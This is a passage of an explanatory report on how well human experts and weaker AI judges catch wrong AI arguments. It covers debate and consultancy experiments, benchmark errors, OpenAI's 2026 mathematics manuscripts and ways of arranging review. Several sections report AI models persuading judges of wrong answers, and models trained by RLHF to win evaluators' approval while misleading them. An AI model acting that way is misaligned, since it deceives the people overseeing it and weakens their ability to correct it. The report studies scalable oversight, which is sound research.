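The sceptical judges rejected wrong advice more often and accepted almost as much right advice, but this difference in selectivity could easily be chance, because each percentage comes from between 40 and 76 sessions. If it is real, one possible explanation is that people with mainstream views trust an argument more when it cites scientific sources, whether or not it uses them correctly.

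Debate removed most of the difference between the groups, with final accuracy at 71% for the mainstream group and 69% for the sceptical group. Mainstream judges abandoned about 13% of their correct first answers after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultancy. Prior beliefs, one of Irving and colleagues' main worries, did not stop either group from improving. But the improvement was only 7 points, and judges still got three claims in ten wrong. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims with LLMs as judges.

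### When the judge lacks skill, not access

Because LLMs are cheap to use as judges, researchers can vary both the judge's ability and the kind of question. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this with nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 made the arguments, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

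On questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than when answering alone. Judges did best when they read the text themselves. On questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judges had the same information as the debaters but less ability. On these questions, debate beat consultancy but was hardly better than no help. It helped GPT-3.5 somewhat, gave Gemini Pro 1.0 no clear benefit, and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate.

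This makes it harder to apply the earlier results to expertise. The large gains came from questions where the judge lacked a text, and a lay person facing an AI's medical argument is more like the judge who lacks the skill. But the judges were AIs with no training in judging debates, so a human might follow the arguments better.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. The lone consultant then persuaded judges about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong, so their selectivity was close to zero. With an opponent present, judges were much better at noticing wrong answers and a little worse at accepting right ones. On the questions about texts, where the AI chose the right answer 88% of the time, judges were more accurate with the lone consultant than with an opponent present, as expected from the break-even calculation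 above.

Khan and colleagues found that more capable LLM judges got more out of debate, but were hardly more accurate in consultancy, where they heard only one side. A capable judge can compare two arguments, but may have nothing to compare a single argument with. If this applied to people, a skilled judge would do little better than a less skilled one against a lone advocate who controlled all the evidence. A subject expert might still do better, because she brings evidence of her own.

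In the same study, the human judges varied much more in accuracy when the consultant was wrong than they did in debates. But each judge heard only about 11 wrong consultants, compared with about 22 debates, so chance alone would make the scores with wrong consultants roughly twice as spread out. The wider spread therefore isn't good evidence that some people are far better than others at resisting a lone wrong advocate.

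### Judges who check a criticism and judges who take it on trust

A more recent paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, studies how judges respond to objections. It tested five pairs of LLMs, each made up of a stronger model and a weaker judge. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, was judged by the older Opus 4.5. The stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of it, the critic, decided whether the solution was right and argued for that view. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, so its disadvantage was again lower ability rather than missing information.

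In three of the five pairs, the judge scored 14 to 16 points higher after a debate than after hearing only a defence of the solution. Debate made almost no difference in the other two. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong solutions. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. When Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts, they found that judges in those pairs had done their own checking in at least 91% of debates.

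In one success, the task was to build a tree, a branching structure of points, in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given number. The program rejected that number only if it was smaller than the number of points, n. Without a critic, the judge ran through the supplied examples, found no fault and accepted the program. The critic objected that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three points, the total can't be below 5, yet the program would accept 3. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program. It only had to check one small claim that it hadn't thought of, not solve the original problem.

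In one of the unsuccessful pairs, a program gave the wrong result when its input was zero, and the critic said so. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed this correct objection with high confidence. It had written out a table that looked like a careful check, but the row for zero described a special rule that the program didn't contain. Overall, gpt-oss-20B checked the solution in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but only 31% with one, so the criticism seems to have replaced its own checking.

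Once a judge had a good objection, further argument added little. In the three successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict after the critic's first message as after a full debate in 94–99% of cases. So an AI critic may help a reviewer nearly as much as a full debate would, at least on tasks like these.

A judge's own ability to solve the problems doesn't fully explain the results. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of its logic problems but gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and gained almost nothing. However, the tasks differed, and among the three judges of programming, the one that benefited was the best programmer. The judge's ability is a promising explanation, but it isn't established, because there were only five pairs and all of them judged problems with definite answers.

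Expertise might help a human judge by letting her check claims against what she already knows. A doctor who hears that 40% of harmless moles are asymmetric can compare the claim with the moles she has seen, while a patient can only decide whom to trust. But the doctor still has to make the comparison, and several of the studies of professionals suggest that people skip checks they could do. Lawyers have filed invented citations even though they know how to search for a case.

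### An experiment with trained experts as judges

These studies compare judges with and without a text, judges with different beliefs, and LLMs of different strength. None compares trained experts with lay people judging the same AI arguments, so they leave open whether a cardiologist would judge two AIs' arguments about a heart drug better than a history professor would.

A direct test would give cardiologists and lay people the same questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Every judge would first answer alone, then read either an AI debate or a single AI consultant arguing for the right or the wrong answer. The AI would write its arguments in advance so that both groups read the same words.

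Researchers could use questions that cardiologists answer correctly about 75% of the time without help, so that accuracy could either rise or fall. They could then compare how often each group switched to right answers and how often it switched to wrong ones.

Another variation could separate the effect of expertise from the effect of access to the evidence. Half of the cardiologists and half of the lay people would read the relevant trial reports, while the rest would see only what the AIs quoted. If lay people with the reports did as well as cardiologists without them, much of the apparent need for expertise would be a need for information. If the reports did not help lay people, training would matter more.

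The experiment would have to be large but feasible. Suppose that with a wrong consultant, cardiologists gave the right final answer 75% of the time and lay people 60%, and that debate cut this gap from 15 points to 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need roughly 560 sessions of each kind per group, or 1,680 per group. At 11 minutes each, the average in the COVID-19 experiment, that is about 300 hours of cardiologists' time. In practice it would take longer, because sessions with the same judge are not independent, and testing access to the reports would add more sessions. Khan and colleagues used over a thousand hours of judges' time, though cardiologists would cost much more per hour.

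## How well do experts review AI work at the limit of their own competence?

Experts who review advanced AI work often have to go beyond their own field, unlike a cardiologist who judges arguments about a heart drug. The AI may combine several fields or claim to have solved a problem nobody had solved before. Reviewers may catch an error, miss it, or be unable to tell whether there is one. Most experiments on wrong AI advice make people choose an answer, so they can't show how often experts would have said they didn't know.

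### How narrow expertise is

GPQA, released in 2023, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, despite spending over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted access to the web.

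Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the others about 12%. On questions like these, a physicist checking an AI's chemistry performs much more like a lay person than like a chemist.

The gap would be smaller on questions that a search could answer. Reviewing an answer also differs from choosing one, since a reviewer may learn where to look from an AI's argument or be misled by it. But even the specialists got at least a quarter of the questions in their own fields wrong, with nobody trying to mislead them.

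GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions, when the benchmark came out, and later models have scored much higher. Comparing these scores with people's isn't fair, because the subset includes only questions that two specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong.

### Reviewers with only a few minutes

A reviewer can also lack the time to use what she knows. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people who had only minutes to check each answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training an LLM to give answers people approve of. The researchers suspected this training could make a model better at winning approval without making it better at the task.

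In a reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right. They could see the passage, the model's answer and its argument. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Nobody told either group whether an answer came from before or after the training.

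The models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, were small even for 2024. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, using either judgements of similar answers or people's general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests. Whether a program passed these tests matched evaluators' verdicts fairly well.

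| Task | Wrong verdicts, before training | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on judgements of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators accepted 18 to 24 percentage points more of their wrong answers. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

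The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so they were not trying less hard. But they had little chance on the reading task, where the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at a normal pace. The result therefore applies mostly to people who can't look at all the evidence. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, so the experiment can't show whether experts would have done better.

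The payments also discouraged people from admitting that they couldn't decide. In the programming task, evaluators who claimed to be certain earned $9 if their verdict was correct and $1 if it was wrong, while those who answered 50% earned $2. Someone with no idea would have earned $5 on average by claiming certainty, so some of the accepted errors may have been guesses. The researchers discouraged answers of 50% deliberately, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as real probabilities.

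*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, raises a more serious dispute about what the training shows. They examined the code and found that the reading model saw only the beginning of each passage during training. In about 86–88% of examples, that was too little to work out the answer. The system that scored its answers didn't see the passage at all, so it could reward arguments only for how convincing they sounded.

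Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and repeated the training based on general preferences with a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher scores without becoming more accurate. They did not repeat the human evaluations. The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the model after its training, but the original experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect.

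### Errors that experts left in their own tests

Experts also miss errors that no AI is arguing for. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems for testing AI, written and vetted by expert mathematicians for the research institute Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in an update to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them thoroughly before it published corrected scores. The corrected set came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% of the problems had errors.

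According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. The share was 43% for the 300 problems in the three easier tiers and 38% for the 50 in the hardest tier, so the hardest problems were no more likely to be faulty. The 42% may include problems whose errors were too minor to count toward the third with "fatal" errors, so we can't tell how many the AI-assisted review missed.

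The original vetting had let 147 faulty problems through. It may have caught many others, so 42% is not the rate at which experts miss errors. But it does show that there was still good reason to doubt a problem after an expert had approved it, even when the answer was short and definite. Where the official answer was wrong, a reviewer who trusted it would have marked an AI's correct answer as a mistake.

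Programming tests have had similar problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing an older benchmark with SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, after a detailed audit of SWE-bench Pro led it to estimate that about 30% of its tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

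The tasks come from real software projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some were too strict, too vague or misleading. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, by a programmer who had checked the whole set, reports that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some tests, for example, passed a solution only if it used the same class names as the original code. A task can be broken without being unsolvable, which may explain why OpenAI's figure of roughly 30% is higher.

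The programmer reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. OpenAI had meanwhile recommended the benchmark for about five months. OpenAI's staff know a great deal about testing AI on code, but finding faults like these requires opening individual tasks and checking whether a correct solution could fail.

### Reviewers who already had an answer

Experts do better when they have worked on the same question themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and processors for experiments to find an answer and write a paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's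 papers.

They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, with confidence of 4 and 5 out of 5. The second paper was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

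That is a clear case of an expert catching a wrong argument, but catching it may not have required much expertise. The agent was told to have other AI systems review its drafts. The reviewer it ran never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the points that the human authors raised later. The final AI review also objected that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish the conclusion. The human authors mainly added a judgment about which faults were fatal. The AI reviews listed those faults among many minor ones, and the agent responded by adding caveats.

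Both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the authors would have recognised a good one. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approach to each question. The papers weren't persuasive either, since the reviewers found them dense and hard to follow, and the agent had rated them as weak rejections in its own reviews. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. So the study shows that people who know a question thoroughly can reject poor AI work on it, but not how they would handle a fluent paper with one hidden mistake.

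Most reviewers know far less about the paper they are reviewing. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

A specialist can catch some errors quickly because she knows one relevant fact. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, corrected them. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing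 papers that he had missed. Bloom didn't have to check any proofs because he knew what the label meant.

Proofs take longer to review. In First Proof, a challenge held in early 2026, mathematicians set ten research problems they had already solved. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several proposed solutions that had looked credible at first, and that proper vetting would take days.

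### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, largely written by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Many of the problems had been open for years, so reviewers often had no earlier solution to compare a manuscript with.

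They still caught some errors quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error, such as a plus instead of a minus, had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

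These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. The real share with errors is probably higher, because the 17 are only those whose errors someone found and reported early on. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (29 November 2026) still mentions only three withdrawals, but much of its expert opinion comes from the first days after the release. In the article, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

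Reports of confirmation are much rarer. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI confirmed the results. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. None of these reports names a manuscript that outside mathematicians have read in full and found correct.

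### Experts who couldn't decide

For some manuscripts, experts could neither find an error nor confirm the result. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

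A badly written proof can be correct, so rejecting one because it is unreadable doesn't mean the editor has caught an error. If this proof is correct, he would be making the same mistake as a doctor who dismisses a correct diagnosis. His rule may still be sensible, since he can't spend weeks on every obscure submission, but it offers no protection against errors in clearly written proofs.

The manuscripts varied in quality. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at cited other mathematicians' work better. Information Age asked another AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the high-profile results. The reply was that the result was "a serious hallucination" and that nobody should cite it without a complete expert audit. That is a reason to check the proof, but neither the reply nor the original manuscript establishes whether the proof is correct.

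An expert who can't follow a proof could still estimate how likely it is to be right if she knew how often the model writes convincing proofs that are wrong. Suppose the model found correct proofs for 350 of the 4,000 problems. A convincing proof would be right about 95% of the time if the model also wrote convincing but wrong proofs for 20 other problems, but only 50% of the time if it did so for 350 others. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help reviewers make this estimate, especially if OpenAI included the failed proofs.

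There are also too many manuscripts for the available reviewers. If a full check took a specialist a week (an invented figure), 722 manuscripts would take nearly 14 years of work. Thousands of mathematicians could in principle share that work, but if expertise within mathematics is as narrow as GPQA suggests it is between sciences, only a few people, who also have other work to do, could check any given manuscript.

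When nobody can judge a result, the default rule determines whether it is accepted. Mathematicians normally don't accept a proof until specialists are convinced, so an undecided reviewer delays a correct proof but does not let a wrong one through. If a company used an AI's work unless a reviewer objected, an undecided reviewer would in effect approve it.

### How the machine-checked results fared

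Some of OpenAI's proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, roughly 215 are without a Lean version, and Sutherland is mostly worried about these.

A complete check in Lean should catch a wrong sign in a proof, so the three withdrawn manuscripts probably weren't fully checked that way. But neither Mint nor Techno-Science reports how many of the 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts had Lean versions, so we can't compare error rates for manuscripts with and without them. Some revisions were to citations and statements of results, which can be wrong even when the proof passes.

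Four larger claims, along with the manuscripts, show how far reviewers had got by early November.

| OpenAI's claim (2026) | Public Lean proof? | What reviewers have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about equations for the flow of fluids (September) | Yes | The Lean code probably proves the result, but does not match the written paper |
| The 722 manuscripts (6 October) | For about 42% of main results | Three withdrawn and 14 revised, with most of the rest undecided |
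| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how fast algorithms can be (26 October) | Yes | Undecided, with specialists studying it |
| Proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, about the space needed to turn a needle (26 October) | Not reported | Undecided, but open to anyone to check |
| Proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists mathematically (26 October) | No | Undecided, and only selected experts have the full proof |

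The Navier–Stokes proof has had the closest published check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, so the mismatch is unlikely to invalidate the result. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

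This case is hard to classify as either catching an error or missing one. Hansen's team caught a real discrepancy, but the Lean check still gave mathematicians reason to believe the result. A reader who works through the paper, however, may be studying an argument that no computer has checked. Anyone who trusted the paper because "the proof" had passed in Lean would have been mistaken about which argument Lean had checked.

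Specialists are also still reviewing AI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, despite a Lean proof. The reviewers include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the reviewers stressed in an open letter that taking part does not mean they certify the result.

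A committee of five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, is deciding what to do with the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof. Its members are as well qualified as any reviewers in this field, and they say they want to be convinced that the proof is correct before they release it. Until they release it, other experts can't find errors that the five might miss.

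## How can expert review be arranged to catch more wrong arguments?

A doctor checking an AI's diagnosis may have only ten minutes, while the physicists checking the Yang–Mills proof can take as long as they need. Her hospital can't quickly make her much more expert, but it can decide whether she sees the AI's answer before giving her own, what warnings and reasons come with that answer, and whether anyone else looks at the case.

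### Who answers first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared doctors who consulted an AI before making their own diagnoses with doctors who consulted it afterwards. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US doctors diagnosed up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group could read its diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. The 43 in the human-first group answered using ordinary reference sources, gave the AI their answers, read its analysis and could then revise. In both groups, the AI could list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor and criticise each diagnosis.

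Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and doctors who first answered on their own scored 82% after seeing it. The difference could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher for the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first). The doctors who first answered on their own had scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of their improvement may have come from taking a second look.

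Two orders with similar averages can still differ in how safe they are when the AI is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that some researchers measure only the joint result of person and AI, which leaves out how people responded to bad advice. Everett and colleagues do not report separate scores for cases where GPT-4 was right and cases where it was wrong. The figures in this table are invented, but they produce exactly the averages in that study if the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100.

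| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Score when the AI is right | 92% | 84% |
| Score when the AI is wrong | 22% | 64% |
| Average over all cases | 85% | 82% |

With these figures, the AI-first doctors do better overall but rarely reach the right answer when the AI is wrong. If the AI were right in only 70 cases out of 100, the AI-first doctors would average 71% accuracy and the human-first doctors 78%.

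Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of dogs, with help from an image model. Radiologists who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed an answer after seeing the AI's. They took about as long as those who saw the AI's findings from the start. For life-threatening findings, the order made little difference.

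Answering before they see the AI's advice seems to make experts defer to it less, but it may not make them better at telling which advice to reject. Physicians in the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues also seemed to defer less when they answered first, though that estimate was very imprecise. If an AI is much more accurate than its reviewers, asking them to answer first could lower their average accuracy even while helping them catch more of its mistakes.

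Answering first also leaves a record of the harm. In the human-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor consulted the AI and fell in 12. This comparison is impossible for the AI-first group because those doctors gave no earlier answer.

But the AI's second opinion wasn't independent. Although Everett and colleagues had told GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time in a sample of 29 human-first cases. In the AI-first group, where GPT-4 hadn't seen a doctor's answers, its lists fully matched a human-first doctor's only 3% of the time. A doctor who took the AI's agreement as confirmation would often have been hearing her own opinion repeated. The software could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before receiving the doctor's answer,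 and by hiding that analysis until the doctor has answered.

### Warning signals

A hospital could also tell doctors which recommendations to distrust. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their trial in Pakistan, where wrong advice had harmed doctors' work despite 20 hours of AI training. This time, 72 AI-trained doctors judged six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

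The control group saw only the recommendations. The other doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a percentage and a coloured light. According to the trial registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

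Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract gives only this combined result for the three right and three wrong recommendations. Quite different effects on the two kinds could have produced it, as these invented examples show.

| What the signals might have done | Right advice | Wrong advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped doctors reject wrong advice only | 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 |
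| Made doctors warier of all advice | −5 | +20.2 | +7.6 |
| Helped with right and wrong advice | +5 | +10.2 | +7.6 |

In the second example, patients would have missed out on some correct diagnoses because of the signals. With half of the advice wrong, the gain outweighs that loss. If only one recommendation in ten were wrong, the loss of 5 points on the other nine would outweigh the gain, and the average score would fall by about 2.5 points.

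The signals might also be less accurate outside the trial. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so the models rating them were often given mistakes they might not have made. In ordinary use, the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own. GPT-5.1 would in effect be rating its own answers, and the other two models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar text.

Misleading information in a question can also make a model's reported confidence useless for spotting wrong answers. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, researchers gave LLMs questions with misleading hints that appeared to come from an authority. The models became less accurate, and their reported confidence was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones.

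Colored warning signals could lead a doctor to check fewer wrong recommendations if too many of those recommendations are marked green. Suppose she carefully checks 60% of recommendations when there are no signals. With signals, she checks 90% of those marked red or orange and 30% of those marked green. If the signals flag 80 of 100 wrong recommendations as red or orange, she checks 78 of the 100. If they flag only 40, she checks 54, compared with 60 without signals. With these habits, the signals help only if they flag more than half of the errors.

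False alarms would also be much more common in practice, because the trial had so many wrong recommendations. Suppose the signals flag 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, four in five flags are correct, but if only one in 20 is wrong, about one in six flags is correct, and doctors may reasonably start to ignore them.

### Explanations that make checking easier

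A doctor who sees a red light knows to check the answer but not how to check it. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to check.

Their main example is an AI that says whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. If it says only "yes", a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the route, she can follow it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. If the route crosses a wall, she still doesn't know the answer, because there may be another route. If the question is which of three exits is closest, seeing the route to one of them hardly helps, because she would need the shortest route to each.

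On this view, it doesn't matter much whether an explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. GPT-4V's explanations of moles would fail the test even if they accurately described its reasoning, because confirming that a mole is asymmetric doesn't confirm that it is melanoma.

Fok and Weld give a calculation that shows how much perfect checking would be worth. If a person can always tell when the AI is right, and otherwise solves the problem herself, then

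accuracy together = AI's accuracy + (1 − AI's accuracy) × person's accuracy

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 alone averaged 87% and doctors without it averaged 75%. If those scores are shares of right answers and the mistakes were unrelated, doctors who always recognized the right answer when either they or GPT-4 had it would have scored about 97%. The doctors scored 82% to 85% with GPT-4, so they couldn't reliably tell when it was right.

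Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments on explained AI advice. They judged that the explanations let people check the advice in five of the tasks, and in all five, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, people with AI did so in only three, and in those three they also did so when the AI's advice came without explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were published, and some of those decisions could have gone the other way. For questions about long texts, for example, they decided that an interactive explanation allowed checking but a fixed written one did not.

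Several later experiments fit the argument. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people checked an AI's verdicts on factual claims and could open two passages of evidence for each, and 64% opened both every time. Explanations did not make them more likely to accept wrong verdicts, and their comments suggest that they often used the passages to spot misleading explanations. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on an LLM whether it was right or wrong, while sources they could check made them rely less on its wrong answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that in a tutoring task, where people had less to check against, written reasons made them more likely to go along with wrong suggestions.

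In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools. They got 48.5% right when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% when an LLM also explained it. The AI alone got 60%. Fok and Weld had classed explanations of logical reasoning as not allowing verification. That may be wrong for the LSAT, because each question contains everything needed to check an argument about it. Even with the explanations, people gave the right answer less than half the time when the AI was wrong.

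The largest recent experiment with specialists is also less favourable to explanations than it first appears. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases with scans to 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Some worked alone, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis.

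Seeing GPT-4's reasoning didn't make radiologists reject more of its wrong diagnoses, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped them find errors. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 in 30% of cases when they saw its reasoning, and in about 28% when they saw only the diagnosis. The reasoning may have made them accept more right diagnoses, and GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). GPT-4 alone still did better than every group of radiologists, so by Fok and Weld's standard the explanations didn't let radiologists check its answers adequately.

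The ranked list of five diagnoses did worst. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. The formats were wrong on different cases, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap. Still, a list of five can look complete and discourage a doctor from considering other diagnoses.

A cited passage has to contain the fact that settles the question, and the reader has to be able to tell whether it does. The study of dermatology physicians by Chanda and colleagues suggests that sources aren't enough if they only appear to verify a claim.

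In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to make explanations more useful for catching errors. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so someone who accepts everything gets only 50%. It also gives equal weight to answers that were easy and hard to judge without an explanation. Two methods reliably helped, and both supplied information that the original explanation lacked. One compared a mathematical solution with the model's other attempts at the same problem, and the other added the results of outside fact-checking to factual answers. Rewording explanations or adding accurate statements of confidence did not reliably help.

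Most of the raters were LLMs, so this is weak evidence about experts. In a test with 19 students, explanations of answers to mathematics problems lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 80.9%.

### A second reviewer

If one expert misses 30% of an AI's errors, how much a second expert helps depends on whether the two miss the same errors.

Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss an error 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so together they catch 91%. Now suppose that a quarter of the errors are of a kind that neither can see, perhaps because they learned the same mistaken rule. Each must then catch about 93% of the rest to reach 70% overall. Together they catch

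0.75 × (1 − 0.067²) ≈ 75%

| Reviewers | Errors caught if misses are unrelated | Errors caught with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 70% |
| Two | 91% | 75% |
| Three | 97% | 75% |

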